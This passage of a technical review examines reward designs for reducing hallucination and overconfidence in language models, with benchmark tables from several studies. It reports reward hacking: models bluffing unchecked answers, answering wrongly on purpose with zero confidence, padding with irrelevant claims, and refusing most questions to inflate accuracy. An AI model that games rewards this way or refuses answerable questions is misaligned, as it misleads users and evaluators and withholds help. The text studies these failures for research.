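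A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. A student practising for a quiz might accept a 50% chance of error, while a doctor looking up a dose would not. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow a target stated in the prompt. With a target of 0.75, for example, the model should refuse often enough that at least 75% of the answers it gives are correct.

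An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, tried this by varying the penalty with the target, but the model behaved the same whatever the target was. He and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals together. With one correct answer, one refusal and two errors, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the refusal's advantage from 0.30 to 0.89. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

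Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so very large penalties can make training unstable. RLEC therefore gradually scales down all the rewards for high targets, which doesn't change the threshold for answering. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions from a maths dataset and from HotpotQA, which includes passages to read with its questions.

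Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's average refusal rate from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

The results differ greatly between kinds of question, which an overall average doesn't show. The next table shows how far the larger model's accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers. RLCR trains a model to state its confidence, and here a separate rule replaced an answer with a refusal if the stated confidence was below the target.

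| Benchmark | Accuracy of RLEC when it had to answer | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, RLCR | Shortfall, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions with passages) | 66.6% | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
| AIME (competition maths) | 27.3% | 22.1 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1% | 10.8 points | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience (specialised facts) | 20.0% | 26.5 points | 27.0 points | 20.9 points |
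| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 37.2 points | 36.7 points | 36.8 points |

On competition maths, the model got most questions wrong when it had to answer, but it met its targets by refusing questions it was likely to get wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, neither method did much better than ordinary training. A model that ignored the target and was right 8.3% of the time would fall short by about 37.5 points on average, and RLEC fell short by 36.8. RLEC refused more often than the ordinary model, which reduced the number of wrong answers, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

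Training on maths problems and HotpotQA questions probably accounts for part of this pattern. He et al. also point out that errors on SimpleQA usually come from missing facts, which leaves few answerable questions to separate from the rest. Unfortunately, models also have the most incentive to invent answers when the facts are obscure.

### Rewards for stated confidence

RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), addresses the second kind of overconfidence. The model gives an answer with a confidence c between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2qc − c², which is highest when c equals q. A model that is right 40% of the time earns 0.16 on average if it reports 40% confidence and −0.09 if it reports 90%. The best possible average is q², so becoming more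 accurate also raises the reward a model can get.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a logarithmic penalty, which punishes a confident error more heavily. Tan, Lin and colleagues say in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026) that this method treats accuracy as secondary to calibration. In July, they studied what happens when such rewards leave out accuracy or give it too little weight.

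If the reward consists only of a penalty on the reported confidence c, −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, the safest strategy is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and report zero confidence. This always earns 0, the maximum. Adding a point for correctness removes the problem, but if the confidence penalty is then doubled, a deliberate error again earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. At 40%, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average and a deliberate error earns 0.

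Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They removed two passages at random from each question in HotpotQA, which left some questions without the evidence needed to answer them. The table shows the share of correct answers on this modified dataset.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
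| Correctness and confidence penalty, as in RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the double penalty did the most damage, in relative terms, on the hard questions. In some cases of this behaviour, the model replied "Unknown" with zero confidence, which the grader counted as wrong. That is arguably an honest refusal, and the double penalty sets the same 50% threshold as a one-point penalty for errors. But on one set of maths problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. The model trained for correctness alone solved 53% of the easier problems, so many of those must have been above the threshold. On two other datasets the double penalty made little difference, so the formula shows when a reward encourages this behaviour but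 not whether a given policy will learn it.

### When one answer pays without a check

The rewards so far require a grader that can tell whether an answer is right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) considers graders that can check only one of two possible answers. For example, a model has to decide whether a program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. No test can prove that a program is correct, so the grader accepts "correct" without proof.

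On a buggy program, the answer "correct" always earns its reward b. Looking for a failing input earns r, but only with the model's success rate q. To a first approximation, training favours the honest attempt when

$$\frac{q\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their code models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. With equal rewards the ratio is 0.735, so bluffing yields more reward, and r would have to exceed about 1.36 times b for bluffing to yield less. They tested the rule on models with 1.5 to about 4 billion parameters, using code, logic puzzles and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything.

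Some runs with a ratio below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding proofs before it stopped trying. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered from an early decline and ended 68% to 85% honest. When a random reward with the same initial average replaced the checker, honesty collapsed in all four runs. A developer can therefore set a high reward for proofs at first and lower it once the model has improved. On a harder logic task, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs. When training used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

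Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also causes errors. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The starting success rate is a useful warning of when bluffing may take over, but a developer can't simply set the reward for proof as high as possible.

In the maths experiment, "I don't know" was the only answer rewarded without being checked. When that reward was high enough, the model ended every run attempting at most 20% of the problems, even though 70% of the answers it gave at the start were correct. Giving no credit for refusals can teach a model to guess, but giving too much can teach it to stop trying.

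The summaries in earlier sections are a looser comparison. A judge without the source article can't check an invented reason for the council's delay, so if the judge likes the added detail, the claim resembles the answer "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov did not test summaries, and the unchecked reward in their experiments was explicit and constant.

### Questioning an answer before giving it

After one of the logic models learned to bluff, a probe of its internal activations could still identify the right answer. A model may therefore have useful information that its answers don't reflect. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of such information with VeriFY, a method that trains a model to question its first answer.

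Altinisik and colleagues train a model to answer a question, write a second question that tests the answer, answer that, and then answer the original question again. If its two answers to the original question conflict, it refuses. The model learns by imitating examples of this whole process, not from a reward. Some examples contain wrong answers, so the researchers leave those passages out of what the model has to imitate, which lets it learn from the checking without also learning the mistakes.

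VeriFY was compared with two other methods, using two models and the trivia questions of TriviaQA. One method trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong, and the other refuses when several sampled answers disagree.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained to refuse past errors | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
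| Refuses if samples disagree | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse past errors | 52.9% | 7.9% | 39.1% |
| Refuses if samples disagree | 54.9% | 6.9% | 38.1% |
| VeriFY | 60.9% | 9.8% | 29.3% |

VeriFY reduced Gemma's wrong answers by 12.3 percentage points and its correct answers by 2.7 points. Training Gemma to refuse questions it had previously answered wrongly reduced wrong answers slightly more, but it also reduced correct answers by 12.7 points. VeriFY had a small advantage over comparing sampled answers for Gemma. For Qwen, VeriFY kept more correct answers than comparing samples did but also left more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Training on other questions from the same dataset probably helped VeriFY. If a model repeats a false answer when it questions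 itself, that answer will still pass the check.

### Whether reward models prefer confident wording

If a preference judge favours answers that sound sure, models may have another incentive not to hedge. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported that reward models tended to favour high stated confidence regardless of an answer's quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models therefore learn to maximise apparent confidence and fluency. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to refuse, cites earlier evidence that RLHF can amplify overconfident language.

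Overconfidence after training doesn't prove that the reward model favoured confident wording. Tan and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness alone, which ignored stated confidence, and these models were still more overconfident than those trained with rewards that penalised poor calibration. In the tests described earlier, LLM judges modestly preferred an assertive tone, and Cao and colleagues found that hedging had little influence on most choices. A reward model could still differ from those judges. A developer could check by scoring the same answers with and without a hedge, separately for right and wrong answers. A useful reward would favour the hedge only when the answer is wrong.

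### From short answers to summaries

A summariser rarely needs to refuse the whole task because it can leave out a doubtful claim. The guessing threshold therefore applies to each claim separately. With a three-point penalty, a summary of the council item should mention a spring date only if the chance that the article supports it is above 75%. But a grader also has to penalise omissions that make a summary useless, such as leaving out the main decision.

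The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every error. If a judge misses enough errors, inventing claims can still raise a model's score. Short-answer benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because they give the grader the correct answer, whereas a judge of summaries has to find the errors itself.

Hedging helps less in a summary than in an answer to a factual question. "Possibly 1912" can be a useful answer to a question about a date, but a summary that says "the delay may last until spring" still adds a claim the council item doesn't contain. Under the definition Yona and colleagues propose, the hedge would keep that claim from being a hallucination, but the claim would still be unfaithful to the source. Their argument covers only short factual questions answered from memory.

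Summarisers do have the advantage of being given the facts. The method by He and colleagues met its targets much more closely on questions with supplied passages than on obscure facts, although it had also trained on questions with passages. A model may more easily notice that an article gives no date than that it never learned one, but short-answer tests can't establish this.

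## Rewards that check claims against retrieved evidence

A grader can check a short answer against a known correct one. A biography or an explanation could contain too many different true statements to list in advance, so a verifier has to find evidence for each claim. Researchers developed this method to evaluate finished models, and several teams have since used its results as training rewards.

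### From an answer to a reward

The procedure follows the same steps as FActScore: extract atomic claims, search for evidence, label each claim, and combine the labels into a reward. The simplest reward is the share of claims that are supported. Each step can introduce errors.

When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. It also counted near-duplicate claims separately, so one biography got credit twice for calling its subject a community leader. It even accepted bare song titles as supported claims.

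An error that the extractor misses can't lower the reward. In *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, GPT-5 was too slow to extract claims during training, so the developers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller model found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, up from 30% before fine-tuning.

The search step adds its own errors, because the verdict depends on which sources the verifier searches. Amatya and colleagues had an untrained Llama model write biographies that averaged 27.6 claims each. Web search results supported 12.0 of these claims, but passages from the subject's Wikipedia article supported only 5.5. If the search finds no evidence for a true claim, the verifier gives it the same label as an invented one. Baichuan-M3's verifier labels uncertain claims separately, but the training penalty treats them like refuted ones.

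Verifiers also misjudge the evidence they find. Two of the authors used web search results to label 300 claims from the reproduction study without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both annotators gave the same label, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. In the other 35% of these rejections, the search results supported the claim. The annotators labelled a claim unsupported when the results didn't settle it, so this error rate doesn't include true claims that were rejected for lack of evidence.

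If the same rates applied to the Llama biographies, the search results would support about 17 of the 27.6 claims, not 12. That estimate is rough, because the two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims, and the claims they disagreed on are probably harder. But it suggests that such a reward often penalises true statements. If the wrongly rejected claims are mostly obscure facts, a policy would learn to leave those out and keep to what is easy to find online.

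The procedure is also slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VeriScore took 235 seconds to check one response with its steps run in sequence and 11 seconds with them run in parallel. Each response needed about 33 searches. The paper's proposed reward takes 57 seconds in sequence and needs no searches, because it relies on checklists prepared before training and on trained reward models. However, a reward model without search can only recognise errors from what it has already learned.

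Baichuan-M3's developers kept the search but stored each verdict and reused it for claims with the same meaning. This removed about 85% of the searches. However, the system sometimes treated claims with slightly different drug doses as the same, so a wrong dose could receive the verdict for the right one.

### The FactGRPO reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made VeriScore fast enough for training by sending its requests in batches to eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which reduced the average check to under five seconds. They then trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to reason before answering factual questions. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the reward is

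$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, w$$

The second term rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. In it, w is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the strength of these two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero and discourages very short answers. An answer with one supported claim scores 0.5, while an answer with ten scores 0.91, although precision is 100% in both cases.

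It doesn't discourage padding, though. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds five true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to 13/16, or 0.81, even though both errors remain.

The relevance term only partly prevents this. The main published version used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. If the judge preferred the original answer to the untrained model's but rejected the padded one, the total would fall from 0.83 to 0.81. With ten irrelevant claims, however, the padded answer would score 0.86 despite the rejection. Padding can't lower the relevance score of an answer that the judge already rejects, and such a rejection is most likely when the model knows little about the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

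The next table shows the published results for different versions of the reward, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
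| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main version) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main version raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%, without lowering the win rate. In one example, the untrained model named the wrong founder for New York's Bellevue Hospital and made up a figure for its annual emergency visits. The trained model left out both claims but added the hospital's address.

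The reward for precision and detail gave the highest precision but also the lowest win rate. A developer who looked only at factual scores would have chosen it, yet Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that models trained with it gave answers containing more general statements with little bearing on the question. Training with DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore had a similar drawback, with a precision of 67.8%, almost as high as the main version's, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

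### Repeating five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of FactGRPO and four other methods for making models more factual. They first tried to repeat each method in its original setup.

| Method | Training signal | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO on pairs ranked by their share of supported claims | Biographies became more accurate, but answers were less helpful than published |
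| FactAlign | KTO on answers and sentences that a claim checker labels good or bad | The released model improved on its starting model, but a retrained one got worse |
| KnowRL | GRPO with points for format, correct answers, refusals and supported reasoning | Accuracy rose because the model refused most questions |
| FactGRPO | The reward described above | Precision rose slightly, and the number of supported claims fell |
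| FAITH | PPO with a reward that depends on whether the model seems to know the answer | The gain was about a quarter of the published one, and the model never refused |

None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME's biographies scored 2.6 points higher than those from ordinary preference training, compared with a published advantage of 5.6. But a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinarily trained model's 38% of the time, compared with a published 51%. Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes because the original reward models were not available, which may account for some of the difference.

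The retrained version of FactAlign left out a mixture of general training data. The original paper also found no improvement without that mixture, so the gain seems to depend on more than the factual labels.

KnowRL shows that a published score can be reproducible but misleading. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, the released model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than the original paper reported. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, and its refusals rose from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

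Amatya and colleagues then trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with each of the five methods and tested every version on the same prompts. The table shows the results for about 490 biographies. Because VeriScore gives credit for irrelevant claims, the last two columns show scores after an LLM filtered out those claims. F1 again uses a target of 20 supported claims.

| Training | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1, filtered |
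|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision, but its biographies contained fewer than one claim on average. FactGRPO's filtered F1 was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's. This difference was statistically significant when the target for supported claims was 20, but not when it was 23.

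Results on short questions were no better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the untrained model answered 41.6% correctly. FactGRPO reduced this to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%, while the other methods made almost no difference.

### Length, format and brevity

According to Amatya and colleagues, the rewards favoured length, format or brevity over factuality. FactGRPO is the clearest example of a reward that favoured length. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with this reward wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The factual part of its reward was 0.93, even though the biography contained nothing about Suarez. The model was trained without the relevance term, but that term could have subtracted at most 0.1.

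Among the FactGRPO biographies, 36% contained at least one claim that was true but irrelevant. This was at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote full-length answers, so it isn't evidence that the reward taught the model to pad. But on a second set of prompts, Alpaca-Fact, filtering lowered FactGRPO's precision more than any other model's, from 62.4% to 47.1%, so the evidence is mixed. The filter also overstates the problem, because when both human annotators gave the same label to a claim it had removed, they agreed with the removal only 55% of the time.

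FactAlign's labels can also encourage a model to make many claims, because they depend on an F1 score that gives credit for up to 100 supported claims. The retrained version gave shorter answers that contained more claims, with the rate rising from 7.7 to 10.0 per 100 words. Unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones.

Format matters most for FactGRPO and KnowRL. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers much higher than the other models' answers only because the others failed its format check. The part of KnowRL's reward that scores supported reasoning looks up Wikipedia pages by title, so it had no effect on open questions, which don't come with a title.

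FAITH's brevity came from training examples with very short answers. The model's biographies averaged 274 words before training and three words after FAITH's first stage, which trains the model to imitate these examples. The average was still three words after reinforcement learning.

The first stage also explains much of the other models' results. Four of the five methods began by training the model to imitate example answers. The later preference or reinforcement training changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points and precision on long answers by less than three. FactGRPO's TruthfulQA score, for example, was already low after the imitation stage. So although the study shows that these rewards would give points for padding, format or brevity, it doesn't show that the rewards caused the differences in the table.

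The study by Amatya and colleagues also doesn't show how well the methods can perform at their best. It used one eight-billion-parameter model and trained each method once, changing only a small set of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources than training the whole model. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number. In its original setup, it improved precision by 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points on two sets of prompts, roughly a tenth of the published gains. Longer training might have recovered more of the published gains, although the reward hardly rose during the 400 steps.

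### Leaving out what the model is unsure of

Luo, Peng and colleagues (May 2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried a different way to keep useful detail. Their method, calibration-aware generation, trains a model to mark which parts of its own reasoning are reliable. After the model reasons about a question and answers it, VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning. A step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold, and thresholds of 40% to 50% worked best.

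GPT-5 next rewrites the answer so that it depends only on reliable steps and adds nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average VeriScore from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model being trained learns by imitating the marked reasoning and the rewritten answers. Smaller models then train further on text they write themselves, guided by a larger model from the same family.

When the trained model answers a new question, it has no search results and has to estimate the reliability of each step itself. VeriScore checks only the training examples, so the model can't look for errors that VeriScore misses. The same is true of DPO on pairs collected in advance.

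For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same models with a version of the FactGRPO reward. The table shows averages over five sets of questions. Recall again depends on a target number of supported claims for each set.

| Model | Precision before | FactGRPO reward | New method | Recall before | FactGRPO reward | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
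| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 69.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 64.1% | 63.2% | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 79.0% |

The FactGRPO reward changed precision by about two percentage points at most, far less than the published gain of 23. It raised recall considerably for the two Llama models, so they learned to include more supported claims without reducing the share of unsupported ones. The binary retrieval reward, which the October study did not test, raised Qwen3-8B's precision by only 2.4 points in the same comparison. Researchers may tune a rival method less thoroughly than their own, so these reruns could understate the effects of both rewards. Still, two teams have now failed to reproduce FactGRPO's large gain in precision.

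Calibration-aware generation raised precision by 7.5 to 9.9 points. Recall rose for the Llama models and fell slightly for the Qwen models, whose final answers were also 56% to 63% shorter. The small drop in recall suggests that much of the removed text contained few supported claims. But recall doesn't count supported claims beyond the target, so the shorter answers may have lost some useful detail without lowering recall.

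The reliability marks affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed unreliable marks to reliable ones before the model answered, its answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

Giving a model the evidence when it answers can help far more than either kind of training. Retrieved documents raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4, while calibration-aware generation without documents reached only 49.6. On FAVA's more general questions, documents raised the score by two points, less than the training did. Documents may help more with biographies because biographies depend on specific facts that are easy to look up and that a small model is unlikely to remember.

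*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related design that does use reinforcement learning. The model lists claims with a confidence for each, and a filter can drop low-confidence claims before the final answer. One part of the reward is the share of claims that someone could verify, which discourages vague remarks that no search could contradict. Other parts of the reward favor relevance to the question and agreement with the model's own reasoning.

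### Penalising errors without losing detail

Baichuan-M3 has 235 billion parameters, far more than the other models here. Its developers had trained its predecessor mainly with a reward based on rubrics for good medical answers. Once that model met the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, which increased the risk of hallucination.

According to *Baichuan-M3*, if the reward simply subtracts the share of claims that are wrong, a model can exploit the penalty by padding its answers or by writing short, cautious ones. The developers therefore changed both the penalty and how it figures in the reward.

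Their penalty groups claims with the same meaning and counts each group once, so repeating a true claim in different words does not lower the penalty. It weights each claim by its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that the verifier labels refuted or uncertain.

This only partly solves the padding problem. If an answer makes ten equally weighted claims and two are wrong, the penalty is 0.20. Paraphrasing the correct claims leaves the penalty unchanged, but adding five new true claims reduces it to 0.13. The weights may not prevent this, because a trivial claim that has its own sentence closely resembles that sentence and so gets a high weight. The rubrics would have to penalise the irrelevant material.

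The size of the penalty also depends on how well the answer does on the rubrics:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,P$$

Here R_task is the rubric score from 0 to 1, P is the penalty, and λ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the rubric score increases. λ is below 0.01 at a rubric score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and above 0.99 at 0.95. The aim is to let the model learn to give good medical answers before the penalty can push it towards caution.

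Under this design, a weak answer loses almost nothing for its unsupported claims. With a penalty of 0.30, an answer with a rubric score of 0.75 keeps a reward of about 0.75, while one with a rubric score of 0.95 drops to 0.65, so the worse answer gets the higher reward. Baichuan-M3's share of refuted and uncertain claims was below 10% even without the factual reward, and at that level better answers nearly always get higher rewards. For a model that hallucinates much more often, the design could favor worse answers.

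The next table compares the final model with a version trained without the factual reward.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factual reward roughly halved the rate of refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. In a separate experiment that started from an earlier version of the model, training on the rubrics alone raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. A fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but severely lowered the HealthBench score. The combined method brought the rate down to about 3.5% and kept most of the quality. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a quality reward can increase hallucination in a large model, although the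 rubrics were medical and the same company built the model, the reward and the factual test.

The developers also checked whether the model's refuted claims matched the results of tests of its internal knowledge. After training with the factual reward, 44.9% of these claims matched, a larger share than before. The reward seems to have mainly removed errors that the model had enough information to avoid, which would leave errors that came from mistaken internal knowledge as a larger share of the rest.

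### Who checked the improvements

Most of these gains were measured with the same kind of check that produced the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore with Llama 3.3 70B in training, then used the tool's original models in the evaluation and replaced the small training judge with GPT-4o. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, but both versions of VeriScore give credit for irrelevant claims. No people checked the answers, because of the cost.

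Baichuan-M3's developers measured hallucinations with a slower version of the verifier they used in training. This version extracted claims with GPT-5 instead of the small extractor used in training, and ran new searches instead of relying on stored verdicts. These changes remove errors from the small extractor and the stored verdicts, but any error in how the verifier reads medical evidence could affect both the training reward and the hallucination measurement.

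Luo and colleagues used VeriScore both to label the training data and to measure precision and recall. They also tested their models on PopQA and GPQA, whose questions have known answers, and calibration-aware generation outperformed the comparison methods on both. These results don't depend on VeriScore, but they cover short answers, while the method aims to improve long ones.

Amatya and colleagues, an outside team, confirmed two of the older gains. They retrained FLAME and found that its biographies became more accurate, though by a smaller margin than published. They also tested FactAlign's released model on 190 prompts, where its F1 was 2.7 points higher than that of the model it was trained from. The gain was 3.1 points with a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of web search, so it doesn't seem to depend on one source of evidence. Both checks were automatic. Their human audit covered only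 50 claims from each model, chosen to balance the verifier's verdicts, so it can show how often VeriScore is right but not which model is more accurate.

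## Rewards that check answers and reasoning against a supplied source

A verifier that searches the web can reject a true claim because it failed to find the right page. When a task comes with its own source, such as an article to summarise, the verifier doesn't need to search. Checking against the source is also stricter, because a true claim that isn't in the source, such as a real complaint about rising costs in Summary B, still counts as unsupported.

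A reward that measures only faithfulness to a fixed source favours text that is copied or short. *GenerationPrograms* (2025), a paper on tracing generated text back to its sources, used MiniCheck to compare several ways of summarising retrieved documents and found that copying sentences was the most faithful on average.

### Entailment rewards for summaries

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) tested such a reward on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The starting model, a large version of Google's T5, had learned to summarise by predicting each article's opening sentence from the rest of the text. Journalists often put details in that sentence that appear nowhere else in the article, so the model had learned to add unsupported details.

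In simplified form, the reward was

$$r = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}) + \alpha\, r_{\text{KL}}$$

P is an entailment classifier's estimate of the probability that the article entails the whole summary. A summary with a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 on this part, and one with 0.1 scores −2.3. The second part is the KL penalty, and α sets its weight.

Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model, answering "no" if a summary departed even slightly from the standard. The table shows two versions of the training, which also differed in how randomly the model chose its words.

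| Measure | Before | After, α = 0.1 | After, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the summary | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| People find it fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| People find that it covers what matters | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Share of its tokens found in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

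With the lighter KL penalty, the classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 percentage points and the human rate by 29, so most of the improvement was real. Roit and colleagues also used the classifier to remove unsupported examples from the training data, but this raised the human rate only to 31.3%.

However, by the end of training the model had little left to learn from the reward. If the 100 rated summaries are typical, at least 38% of all summaries after training passed the classifier but were rejected by the human raters. These made up almost nine in ten of the summaries the raters rejected, compared with at least half before training. Some may be borderline cases, since the raters were very strict.

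The summaries became 18% shorter and shared more words with the article. People still found that they covered the important points more often than before, so the model seems to have dropped mainly unsupported or minor details. However, a one-sentence summary has few points to lose, so longer summaries might lose more important points under the same reward.

### Keeping summaries informative

More recent methods try to avoid depending on a single metric. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, have a model write two nearly identical summaries of each document, for instance its most probable and second most probable. Two lightweight metrics, one based on entailment and the other on similarity of meaning, score both summaries. DPO training uses only the pairs on which the metrics agree.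 Because the summaries differ so little, style can hardly explain why the metrics prefer one over the other.

If each metric picked the more faithful summary 65% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 55% of pairs and be right on 78% of those. The filter can't remove errors that both metrics share. Ye and colleagues report gains for models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, but they measured those gains with other automatic metrics and ChatGPT.

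Another approach also rewards coverage. *SUMONE* (2026), a method for summarising an AI agent's past activity, hides parts of the original record and tests how well they can be reconstructed. An LLM judge scores each reconstruction on precision (how much of it the original supports) and recall (how much of the original it recovers). The recall score discourages very short summaries but favours very long ones, so the reward subtracts a penalty for length. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains a model to update a summary as new text arrives, evaluates truthfulness and usefulness in separate comparisons, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other.

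### A correct answer from unsupported steps

Questions about a document create a different problem, because a model can answer them correctly without relying on the document. Suppose a model reads the council item and has to say whether the council set a new date. It reasons that the council delayed the repair because costs were rising, and that councils usually wait for a new budget in such cases, so there is no new date. The answer is correct, but the item mentions neither costs nor a budget.

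If a model invents a reason why a council delayed a repair but still answers a question correctly, rewarding the answer makes every step of its reasoning more likely, including the invented reason. The same reasoning produces a wrong answer if the next question is why the council delayed the repair.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured this effect in a medical model built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model looks up guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, summarizes the evidence with a citation for each claim, and then answers an exam question. The model chooses its own passages, so the source isn't strictly supplied, but the check compares each claim only with the passages cited for it.

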